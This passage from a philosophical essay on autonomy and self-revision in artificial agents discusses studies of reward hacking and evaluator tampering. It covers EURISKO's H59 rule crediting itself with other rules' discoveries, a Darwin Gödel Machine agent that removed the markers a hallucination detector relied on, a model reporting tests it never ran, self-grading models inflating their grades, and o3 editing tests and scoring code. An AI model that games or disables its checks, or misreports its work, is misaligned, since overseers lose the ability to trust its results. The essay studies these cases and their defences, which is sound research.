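One reader replied that people constantly take on the values of the groups they join, usually without harm. The reader then considered other rules for when a change is illegitimate. Perhaps it is illegitimate if something physically intrudes on the brain, as heroin does, but antidepressants do this too, and people may have good reason to take them. Perhaps the person has to consent, but she may not know what a drug will do to her. Even informed consent may not be enough. If a pill paid you a million dollars and made you slightly more like a murderer, each one you took would make you more willing to take the next, so a series of consents could end terribly.

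Another reader questioned the need to be able to stop. Some good changes may be like crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. If a person would endorse the crossing both now and after full reflection, committing her to finishing it might be acceptable. Ammann saw the appeal but doubted that there is a single fully reflective self to consult, or that we could know what that self would endorse. She accepts that her standard would sometimes forbid good results, and that it would probably rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

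Her account works less well when an agent changes itself. The chess program determines the process completely and could use the same bug to change back, but it has no reason to. Daniel could still get bored, which gave him a motive to stop if the music never improved. So the ability to reverse a change is of little use unless the agent keeps some possible motive for reversing it. Suber suggests giving a revision a time limit so that it expires automatically, which machines could do more easily than people. The agent would then return to its old criterion and could judge the results, though only by that criterion.

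### Criteria that all came from training

Some philosophers have asked what it would take for an artificial agent to be autonomous in this fuller sense. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) describes an imaginary agent called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She can guide her behaviour by rational reflection. Her judgements about what is worth doing are coherent and reasonably accurate, and she acts on them effectively. She is good at learning about the world and the likely results of her choices. She also has the right kind of history, which might mean that no process has bypassed her control over her own mind and left her with values that she can't shed and that determine her behaviour.

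Mogensen claims that these conditions are together enough for autonomy, but not that any of them is necessary. He uses them to argue that an agent that meets them could deserve respect even if it felt no pleasure or pain and nothing could benefit or harm it. Interfering with its self-government could then wrong it. If he is right, developers who overwrote the values of an AI like Artemis might be doing to it what the dean did to Beth.

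The condition about history is the hardest for an AI to meet. Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, but they still doubt that it would be autonomous. A robot needs some objective before it can do anything, including learn, and its makers have to supply one. Hakli and Mäkelä treat a reward function as an attitude that the robot can't shed. Mele similarly considers an agent's values compelled if a devil creates the agent with unsheddable values already in place, even though the agent had no capacities for the devil to bypass.

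Part of this argument depends on what training produces. If Turner is right that an agent trained by reward need not want reward, the reward function may never become one of the agent's own attitudes. We should then ask what values training did produce, and whether the agent can assess and revise them.

The argument may also prove too much. An infant doesn't choose to want food or comfort, and could hardly learn anything without such wants. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that engineering is a different kind of influence from genes and upbringing, and closer to manipulation. But Mele himself rejects the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they are responsible for some part of the state of mind behind it, since no child could then become responsible. If unchosen starting points don't disqualify children, they don't obviously disqualify machines. A more relevant difference may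 be that children can later question much of what they started with, though engineers could in principle build a machine that can do the same.

Mele's negative condition supports the same conclusion, because it applies to people who were responsible for a long-standing set of values before manipulators reversed it. A system in its first hours of training has no such values, so training can't reverse them as the dean reversed Beth's. This objection therefore fails, though that doesn't show that the system is autonomous.

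Later training is different. Suppose a system can already assess its standards and has acted on them for some time when its developers train it to hold the opposite ones. It would be in roughly Mickey's position, or in Beth's if it had helped to shape its earlier standards. We could ask whether the change used its capacity for assessment or bypassed it. A system that reads the case for a new standard, looks for mistakes and adopts it has a different history from one that its developers train to apply that standard, even if the two behave identically afterwards. But earlier training also determines what the first system finds persuasive. If its developers had trained it to accept exactly these arguments, letting it read them would only be a slower way of installing the standard.

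## EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine: good and bad revisions in one program

A program can acquire new standards by trying many variants of its own rules and favouring the ones that earn a high rating, without anyone arguing for those standards or training it to hold them. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford University, worked roughly this way. It revised some of its ratings based on the results of simulated battles, but one of its rules also reached almost the highest possible rating by assigning itself credit for other rules' discoveries.

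### How EURISKO rated its ideas

Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored mathematics by following heuristics, or rules of thumb, that he had written for set theory. It rediscovered arithmetic and the prime numbers, but the share of its concepts that were worthwhile then dropped from 62.5% to less than 10%, according to the journalist George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). Lenat decided that the heuristics no longer suited the concepts AM had reached. In EURISKO he stored heuristics in the same format as concepts, so that the program could test, change and replace them.

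In EURISKO, each concept or rule was a record with labelled slots (Lenat, 1983). One slot, Worth, held a number between 0 and 1,000. Other things being equal, the program selected rules with a higher Worth to run, so these numbers served as working criteria. When they changed, the program spent its time differently.

EURISKO could also change the rules themselves. A rule called H12 had often succeeded, so another rule led EURISKO to make it more general by replacing an "and" in H12's test for relevance with an "or". The new version met its test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than the old one. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. Most of these were likely to be wrong or too extreme, so the program gave each one only some chance of taking effect and recorded how it performed. It eventually kept one and a variant of another.

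### The Energy Gun

In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on spaceships. The program simulated battles, changed its designs and looked for general lessons in the results. It started with a Worth of 500 for the Energy Gun. Dozens of simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless. Almost all the ships soon had such armour, ships with energy guns kept losing, and the gun's Worth fell to 100.

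The same record had a second rating, MyWorth, which measured how useful the record had been to EURISKO, for instance by suggesting analogies. MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 for a different reason. The program had spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and found little. Worth rated the guns themselves and MyWorth rated the benefits of having a concept of them, a difference that resembles Parfit's distinction between object-given and state-given reasons. A program that merged the two numbers might have stopped using a good weapon because thinking about it was unproductive.

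The gun's Worth depended on the outcome of battles fought under the rules of a game. Under one rule, a hit to the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first such hit did no harm. Lenat accepted that the program had found loopholes in the rules rather than insights into naval warfare. He wanted to win the tournament, and EURISKO's fleets won it in 1981 and, under changed rules, in 1982. A navy that had used the program to plan real ships could fairly have called the same designs gaming.

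EURISKO didn't do all this alone. Lenat checked its runs about every 12 hours, removing rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for winning. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats Schmidhuber's 1987 point that the program's success depended heavily on its user as an outside evaluator. This criticism applies less to the change to the Energy Gun, because the battle results explain that change.

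### The rule that took the credit

H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, and its Worth quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 entered its own name as one of the discoverers. Johnson tells what seems to be the same story without the rule's number, and writes that the rule "had learned how to cheat". White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the program's code has since turned up in a public archive, so it may now be possible to check the details.

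Lenat doesn't give a formula for a rule's Worth, but a simplified one shows how the trick could work. In this version, a rule's Worth is the average Worth of the conjectures that list it as a discoverer. Suppose four conjectures have Worths of 200, 300, 950 and 980. A rule that discovered the first three gets (200 + 300 + 950)/3, or about 483. H59 discovered none of the four, and all of them would still exist if it were deleted, but by adding its name to the last two it gets (950 + 980)/2 = 965.

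This kind of trick was hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code and could have changed any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually set aside "a small 'meta-level' of protected code" that the rest of the program could not modify.

He also describes a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. The rule was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to select it as one of the first to eliminate. It could have destroyed much of what the program had learned, but it did not inflate its own rating, so a revision can be disastrous without involving tampering.

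### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that lets the model use tools, such as a file editor. The agent can edit this code, but the model stays fixed. The system tests each change on programming problems, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires proof that a change will help.

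The system keeps an archive of agents. At each step it picks a parent at random, favoring agents that score well and have few working descendants. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores poorly, because a poor agent may have excellent descendants. An agent can't change how the archive works or how the system chooses parents.

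After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, up from 20% for the original agent. It had learned to replace short passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and choose among them. The same agent solved 28.9% on Polyglot, a second benchmark not used in the run, while the original solved 14.2%. It also did much better than the original when Zhang and colleagues swapped in a different language model. The improvement therefore did not come only from fitting, or rigging, one set of tests.

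### Invented tool use

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the system fix a fault in the language model it used. When the model's input became very long, it sometimes wrote both a tool request and the tool's reply as ordinary text. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed and explained what each had checked, although it had never run them.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had been imitating tool use. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks and averaged the results. An agent earned one point on a task if the model hadn't invented any tool use, and only then could it earn up to one more for using tools in all its calls to the model.

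The run lasted 150 steps. Node 96, one of the agents it produced, scored an average of 1.67, which could result from full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported result when the tool had not run. Zhang and colleagues consider this a partial solution that did not exploit the score.

Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not fixed the underlying problem. It had stopped adding the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find. A comment in the new code described the edit as a switch to a "structured format", which makes it sound like routine tidying.

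In this run, the agents couldn't see the functions that checked for invented tool use. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the score more often when those functions were visible, but don't report how much more often. Hiding the functions evidently didn't prevent the problem, because they relied on information from code that the agents could edit.

### Four changes compared

The three questions about the world, reasons and prior ends have fairly clear answers in these cases if we take the prior ends to be the purposes for which people set up each program.

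| Change | What it altered | Does the rating still depend on the work? | What would favour it if the rating didn't rise? | Effect on the earlier aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Gun falls to 100 | A rating that guides ship design | Yes, through simulated battles | Ships do better with other weapons | Serves it |
| H59 rises to 999 | The record of discoverers, and through it a rating | Only on other rules' work | Nothing | Defeats it |
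| Node 96 scores 1.67 | How the agent handles reports of tool use | Yes | The agent relies on fewer invented results | Partly serves it |
| Node 114 scores 2.0 | The evidence for the detector | Not on whether the model invents results | At most, a tidier log | Defeats it |

The Energy Gun is the simplest case of a good revision: lowering its rating made the program's judgement more accurate. If armour had been too expensive to fit, the battles could have gone the other way and the gun might have kept its 500 points.

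H59 is more complicated because its Worth still depended on other rules making good conjectures that it could claim credit for. But H59 could not lose Worth by failing to discover anything itself. It left EURISKO's method of rating rules alone and gave that method false information, which Everitt and Hutter would call input tampering. The result was still a revised criterion, since EURISKO used Worth to decide which rules to run.

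Node 96 and node 114 both changed text that the detector examined, so that alone can't distinguish them. Node 96's ancestors deleted a reported result because no tool had run, which made the record more accurate. In effect, they had adopted a new working standard that a result counts only if it came from a tool. Node 114 removed the markers, which made it harder to tell real results from invented ones.

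Node 114 changed the evidence that the scoring rule was applied to. Its edit left the rule and the instruction to stop inventing tool use unchanged. This is therefore tampering without revision of any criterion, as it was when the agent on the grid walked round the user.

### Whether the programs had reasons

The table's fourth column lists considerations that would favour each change, but they did not necessarily influence the program. H59 could not weigh considerations. EURISKO's procedures produced it and its high rating kept it in use, which explains why it persisted without supposing that it wanted credit.

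EURISKO as a whole had something closer to reasons. Each task on its agenda came with a list of considerations in its favour, and the program rechecked them before starting. If they were out of date, it lowered the task's priority and might do something else first. Similarly, the losses in battle both counted against energy guns and caused the program to rate them lower. Whether or not EURISKO understood these considerations, its behaviour depended on them in roughly the way a sensible person's would.

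The Darwin Gödel Machine generates a written reason for each change. The reason given for a more precise editing tool, for example, was that replacing whole files risked losing unrelated code. But the system selects parents by their scores, not by the quality of their explanations. Nodes 6 and 24 were both meant to make file editing more precise, one by extending the existing command and the other by replacing it. Node 6 solved 23.3% of its problems, while node 24 solved 40.5% and had many successful descendants.

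Selection explains why a change spreads, but not why it first appeared. Natural selection may explain the human taste for sugar, yet a person can still choose a pear because it is ripe. Agents exploited the score more often when they could see the functions that checked their work. This suggests that information about the scoring influenced what the model proposed, since visibility shouldn't matter if the proposals were random. The evidence is not conclusive, because the visible functions may also have been easier to alter by accident.

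We can't tell why the model made the edit at node 114. It couldn't see how the detector worked, and it may have preferred another way of keeping logs. But it had an instruction to leave the markers alone, so the edit was unauthorized whatever the reason. That doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

An accusation of cheating therefore makes no sense for H59 and is unproven for node 114. Both can still be classified as tampering, because Everitt and Hutter's definition doesn't require a guilty motive. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, go further and exclude intent from their definition. They study changes to an agent's *harness*, the code around its language model, including the parts that run tests and record results. An auditor must be able to identify tampering by comparing the old and new versions, without asking whether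 the change benefited the model. One of their examples is an edit that overwrites the recorded accuracy with 1.0, much like the function that the chess program could install.

They had a language model audit the published runs of several self-improving systems. It reported tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's steps and in 73.6% of those of HyperAgents, a successor that works in other fields besides coding. These figures need caution. When Wang and colleagues planted edits whose status they knew, the auditor found 74.9% of the tampering but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If it made errors at that rate independently, it would raise at least one false alarm in a step with ten harmless edits with probability

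$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^{10} \approx 0.48.$$

The definition also covers incomplete records and results credited to the wrong source, some of which may be ordinary bugs.

When we can't establish an agent's reasons, we can replace the second question by asking whether the change would still have been selected if the program couldn't have influenced the measurement behind the score. The Energy Gun would still have lost points if somebody else had run the battles. H59 would have lost its rating if Lenat had kept the list of discoverers himself. Node 96 would presumably have kept much of its score under a separate record of tool use, and node 114 would not. Passing this test doesn't show self-government, since a thermostat that someone recalibrated by trial and error could pass it.

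### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Lenat's remedy of keeping the judging code where the program can't change it is still the usual one. Zhang and colleagues kept the procedure for choosing parents fixed, and suggested exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) reports that language-model agents often manipulated the evaluation when they could edit its code. It recommends publishing each score with a check that the evaluation wasn't tampered with.

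Protecting the scoring code isn't enough, as node 114 showed. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) points out that a coding agent's grade also depends on the tests, the tools that run them, and the files and reports they use. If the agent can reach any of these, it may be able to change its score without improving its work.

Several newer systems therefore judge changes with material the agent never handles. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), AIDE² keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using separate problems for making changes, selecting among them and measuring the final result.

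*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes agents that receive values to guide which improvements they attempt, and a separate list of rules that are "not yours to revalue". One rule forbids them to look for or optimize any outside measure of their own process. These rules are still only instructions, and an instruction did not stop node 114. The system also keeps the problems used for scoring outside the agents' workspace, which is a stronger safeguard.

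A protected evaluator can also be wrong. *SEIS* (2026) describes agents that improve the software for running language models. In four cases, the agents' software passed the evaluation but broke something the evaluation didn't check. One version left out about 39% of the model's vocabulary, yet its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell by only 1.36 percentage points. The researchers revised the evaluation themselves, much as the elevator's designers revised their reward function. They say a natural next step is to let the agents revise it too.

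Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) have already tried a limited version of this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. In one experiment, some agents write scientific papers while others review them, and both improve during the run. A single reviewer judges all the papers for a fixed period. During that time, possible replacements take a separate test, in which they try to match known decisions to accept or reject papers. At the end of the period, the best candidate takes over only if it beats the current reviewer on that test. The system then discards the old reviewer's scores so that it never mixes scores from two standards.

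This arrangement limits how much worse the evaluator can become at a replacement. Let $Q(e)$ be evaluator $e$'s true accuracy on the fixed test and $\hat Q(e)$ an estimate that is wrong by at most $\eta$. The new evaluator must have at least as high an estimate as the old one, so

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge \hat Q(e_{\text{new}}) - \eta \ge \hat Q(e_{\text{old}}) - \eta \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta.$$

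If the old reviewer is right 80% of the time and the estimates are accurate to within 2 percentage points, the new one must be right at least 76% of the time. Small losses could accumulate over many replacements if the system made new estimates each time. When it can compare candidates exactly on the full test, every replacement is an improvement.

A separate panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of the papers by writers that had developed alongside changing reviewers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. The researchers also corrected reviewers that were too lenient towards machine-written work by collecting papers that a previous reviewer had accepted and rewarding its possible successors for rejecting them. They continued until a reviewer was equally strict with human and machine authors.

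In effect, the system keeps an original standard for judging later ones, the precaution that the limited chess program needed. This also guards against the drift that researchers have seen when models train on grades they give themselves. But the agents can't revise the scoring code or the test that the system uses to choose reviewers. That test would penalize a reviewer for noticing a real merit that the people behind the original decisions had missed.

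## Language models that grade themselves

The fixed test in the Red Queen Gödel Machine limits how lenient its reviewers can become. Without such a test, a model could raise its score by giving itself better marks. David Africa and Hans Ting studied this case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* in November 2025. They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence.

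### Three ways to reward the same work

Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In each round the model wrote an output and received a reward. The training algorithm made that output more likely if the reward was above its recent average, and less likely if it was below. Africa and Ting compared three conditions:

- *Control*: an outside measure of the answer sets the reward.
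- *Honest*: the model also grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward ignores this grade.
- *Selfgrade*: the model's own grade is the reward.

*Honest* and *Selfgrade* use the same prompts, so the obvious explanation for a difference in grades is that only *Selfgrade* rewards high grades. On summarization, Llama's reward in *Selfgrade* rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in *Control*. Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries in *Selfgrade* and 0.55 in *Honest*.

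"Accuracy" here is a ROUGE score, which measures how much of the wording a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score badly. If accuracy in *Honest* was also around 0.20, the model was giving itself about 0.75, which might be a fair mark for a decent summary. The inflation of 0.55 is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because every condition is scored with ROUGE, and a fall from 0.20 to 0.05 suggests that self-grading harmed the summaries as well as the grades.

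Inflation on the film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that inflating a grade is more attractive when a task is ambiguous. But inflation can never exceed 1 minus the accuracy, so a model that classified 80% of the reviews correctly would show inflation of only 0.20 even if it gave itself the top grade of 1 every time.

Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting propose that capable models may treat the task and the grade as "additive reward sources". In *Selfgrade*, though, a correct answer earns no reward unless it affects the grade. A simpler explanation seems to be that Mistral could already do arithmetic and that training gave it little incentive to stop answering correctly.

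Llama's poor summaries have a similar explanation. The algorithm adjusts the answer and the grade together, so when a bad summary is followed by a 1, it reinforces both. Once nearly every grade is 1, the reward barely differs from its recent average, so learning almost stops and little pushes the summaries back towards the article. Suppose that average keeps 90% of its old value each round and stands at 0.5 when the model starts giving itself a 1 every time. After $n$ more rounds, the reward exceeds the average by $0.5 \times 0.9^n$, which is only 0.06 when $n = 20$.

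### The dominance lemma

Africa and Ting also prove that, under certain assumptions, manipulating the measurement is always the best choice. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that in every state the agent has an action $a_w$ that makes the observed reward 1, and that honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1.

An agent that always chooses $a_w$ collects $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. If it works honestly for one step and then does the best it can, it collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Manipulating at once is therefore better by at least

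$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

If a model's best summaries would earn a reward of 0.20, it gains 0.80 by awarding itself a 1 now instead of one step later. As with the chess program's rewrite, the gain is smaller when honest work earns a higher reward. The discount factor cancels because the model can still manipulate the reward at the next step, so by working honestly for one step it loses only the difference between the two rewards at that step.

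The lemma predicts inflated grades but does not predict bad work, because in *Selfgrade* a 1 is worth the same after an excellent summary as after nonsense. Llama's collapse and Mistral's sums are both consistent with the lemma.

It also assumes that manipulation always succeeds. Suppose an outside grader inspects a random fraction $q$ of the answers and gives a reward of 0 whenever it finds an inflated grade. The expected reward is then $1-q$ for inflating and $r_{\text{task}}$ for honest work, so inflating yields more reward as long as $q < 1 - r_{\text{task}}$. If a model's summaries would receive 0.20 when graded honestly, the grader would have to inspect more than 80% of them to make honest work the better strategy.

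Real training can need much less supervision than this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from its own evaluations of its solutions. Its accuracy improved at first, then levelled off. When training continued long past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that its evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

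Inspecting 1% of answers should, by the calculation above, deter an ideal reward maximizer only if it already gets a reward of at least 0.99 honestly. The lemma describes the best policy for such an agent, but training produces whatever policy its updates lead to. As Turner's argument about reward implies, a model can also learn to produce highly rewarded outputs without having reward as a goal. A few reliable grades may be enough to keep a model from learning the exploit, even if the exploit would increase its reward.

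Self-evaluation doesn't always spoil training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well on four benchmarks when it judged itself as when much larger models judged it, including one with 30 billion parameters. But the collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* came late, so good results from a run of ordinary length don't show that a longer one would be safe.

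### A new standard, a false report or a habit

The experiment doesn't show what changed in Llama. It may have come to count poor summaries as good ones. It may still have been able to tell them apart but reported false grades, like the student with the grade book if he knows he didn't earn his A. Or it may only have learned to write a high number after every summary. Only the first of these changes would be a revision of its criterion.

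Researchers could investigate by having the model judge a fixed set of summaries before and after training. Other models would write the summaries, some of which should be good, some poor and some gibberish, and nothing would depend on the grades. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| What training changed | Grades for other models' summaries | Choice between a good and a poor summary |
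|---|---|---|
| The standard | Higher for the kind of summary it now counts as good | Often picks the poor one |
| The report | Much as before, if it misreports only when the grade counts | Picks the good one |
| A habit of writing high numbers | High for everything, including gibberish | Picks the good one |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of how models grade medical answers, provides a suitable measure. Let $s_{kqj}$ be judge $k$'s average score, out of 5, for model $j$'s answer to question $q$. With $J$ judges, model $j$'s bias towards its own answer is

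$$B_{jq} = s_{jqj} - \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \ne j} s_{kqj}.$$

All the judges see the same answer, so its quality can't explain why their scores differ. Suppose the outside judges give Llama's summary an average of 2 before and after training, while Llama's own score rises from 3 to 5. Its bias has then grown from 1 to 3, but if it has become just as generous to everyone else's summaries, it isn't specially favouring its own. The medical study also had the judges rank the answers, and the rankings did not have to follow the scores. A model that gave every summary a 5 but still ranked them sensibly would have kept much of its old standard.

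*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) comes close to this test. The study trained a small model on its own verdicts about moral arguments and compared those verdicts with human ratings before and after training. The same network wrote and judged, so training it for one role also changed it in the other. The small judge agreed with people in 78.5% of the comparisons it resolved, but it left about a third unresolved. Anyone who ran the test on Llama would need to know how unreliable Llama's judgements were before training.

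A change in how a model writes is poor evidence of a change in what it prefers when judging writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared language models at successive stages of training. Training made their stories more predictable but hardly increased their preference for such stories when judging. The trained judges also failed a basic check of whether they could judge creativity, so the stability of their preferences may not mean much.

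Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers using this activity predicted whether a model's answers were correct better than its stated confidence did. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal directions for stated confidence and actual accuracy were nearly at right angles in a 7-billion-parameter model. Training could therefore raise a model's stated confidence without much affecting its internal information about its accuracy. If such a classifier could still identify Llama's bad summaries after *Selfgrade* training, that would be evidence against the idea that training had revised Llama's standard, though it wouldn't prove that Llama used the information.

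Africa and Ting report no tests of this kind. A habit of writing high numbers seems the most likely explanation, because the reward depended only on the number and the training was short. Even then, the result could count as tampering, as it did for EURISKO's H59.

### Larger models and their scoring code

In Denison and colleagues' 2024 experiments, models edited their own reward code in fewer than 1% of trials. Later studies have found models interfering with their scoring much more often in some settings, but these studies use different models and tasks and often count gaming and tampering together.

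METR, an organization that measures what advanced AI systems can do, describes tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). An early version of o3 changed tests or scoring code, or exploited other loopholes, in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On another set, where it could see the whole scoring function, it did so more than 43 times as often, and on one task it eventually did so in every run. In a follow-up test, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

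Reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to contribute to specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of models before and after this training and found that the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding tasks and 43% elsewhere. Most of the paper's tasks test gaming, but one is closer to feedback tampering. In that task, a customer service model has to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measure whether it leaves the link out more often for angry customers.

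*RewardHackingAgents* reports that agents tried to change the evaluation code in half of their runs, although nobody had told them to. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two models were small and the study counted any edit to the evaluation file as an attempt. The rate was also one half for each model, and each ran equally often under two agent designs, so one design may have always edited the file while the other never did.

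Changes like these can last when agents build on earlier versions of themselves. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents. The final agents contained an average of 3.5 suspected cases of tampering in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in HyperAgents. Some of these had appeared in the first ten steps and survived for dozens more. The same imperfect auditor identified these cases, so some may be harmless.

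In August 2026, METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

### Saying that one has departed from the request

After o3 produced one plan for cheating, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions had matched what the user wanted. o3 differs in this from older examples such as the boat in CoastRunners, which had no concept of what its designers intended.

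An answer given afterwards doesn't show what influenced the model at the time. A model might recognize cheating when it rereads its plan, even if it didn't consider whether it was cheating while making the plan. METR also examined samples of o3's written reasoning, and the flagged ones contained reasoning about how to cheat. At least in those cases, o3 didn't cheat by accident and recognize it only later.

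The prompts in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* left out the purpose of each game, so the models had no stated request to depart from. In a version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini wrote in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth between two squares, and kept doing so. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9 on the designers' hidden measure when it had no stated goal, and 22 when it was told to complete laps. The maximum was about 45, so not knowing the goal explained much of its failure but not all.

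In the same study, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored highly for the wrong reason on a test of whether agents let themselves be interrupted. It walked straight into the square that could shut it down, and its reasoning shows that it had mistaken the square for something to collect.

Researchers can change a model's beliefs about what will be rewarded and see whether its behavior changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor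 not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task by breaking that promise.

Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be the rate of behaviour $f$ in the copy that believes the grader wants $f$ and the developer doesn't. The effect of the grader is then

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

An early version of o3 broke the promise (the behavior $f$) 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished and 24% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, a difference of 16 percentage points. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, a difference of 78 points. The late version often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning.

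The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that its developers did not.

This experiment tests whether an agent's reasons would still favour a change that didn't raise its score. For the late version of o3, the answer was mostly no. It could state what its developers wanted and still act to satisfy the grader instead, so it hadn't simply forgotten the developers' standard. It is less clear that it had ever held that standard itself. Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether such a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, since their measure gives the same result in both cases.

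The evidence is also limited because it comes from a single training run of one family of models, and the documents may have changed more than the beliefs they were meant to change. But the method also gave sensible results on models from another group, Redwood Research, which had rewarded them for passing coding tests until they learned to edit the tests. These models' documents concerned a harmless choice between two ways of building a list in code. In gpt-oss-120b, the average effect of the grader's preference rose from 33 points before the reward-hacking training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Neither set of documents mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

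A model that doesn't mention its grader may still take it into account. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

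## Autotelic agents that decide what counts as progress

People chose the tasks for the models in the last section, even when the models graded their own work. An *autotelic* agent (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") chooses its own goals and practises reaching them without anyone rewarding it for a particular task. Researchers build these agents to pick up a wide range of skills, as children do when they play. Such an agent has to judge whether it is improving, so a change in how it judges can look like a gain in skill.

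### Goals and their tests

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair $g = (z_g, R_g)$. Here $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, such as a block's target position, and $R_g$ is a test that measures how far the agent has achieved it. A simple test returns 1 if the block is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its target and 0 otherwise.

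An autotelic agent needs a way to generate goals, a success test for each goal, and a rule for choosing what to practise. It picks a goal, acts, applies that goal's test and learns from the result. It can also learn from failure by *hindsight relabelling*, which treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at whatever the agent did achieve.

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals. Its designers may still supply the range of possible goals, the tests and the rule for choosing among them.

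### Surprise and the noisy television

One early rule told agents to go wherever their predictions failed. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big),$$

where $x_t$ is what the agent sees, $a_t$ is its action, and $\phi(x_{t+1})$ is a summary of what it sees next. The less probable the agent's model considered that summary, the larger the reward. These agents had no explicit goals, but their designers faced the same problem of defining what is worth exploring.

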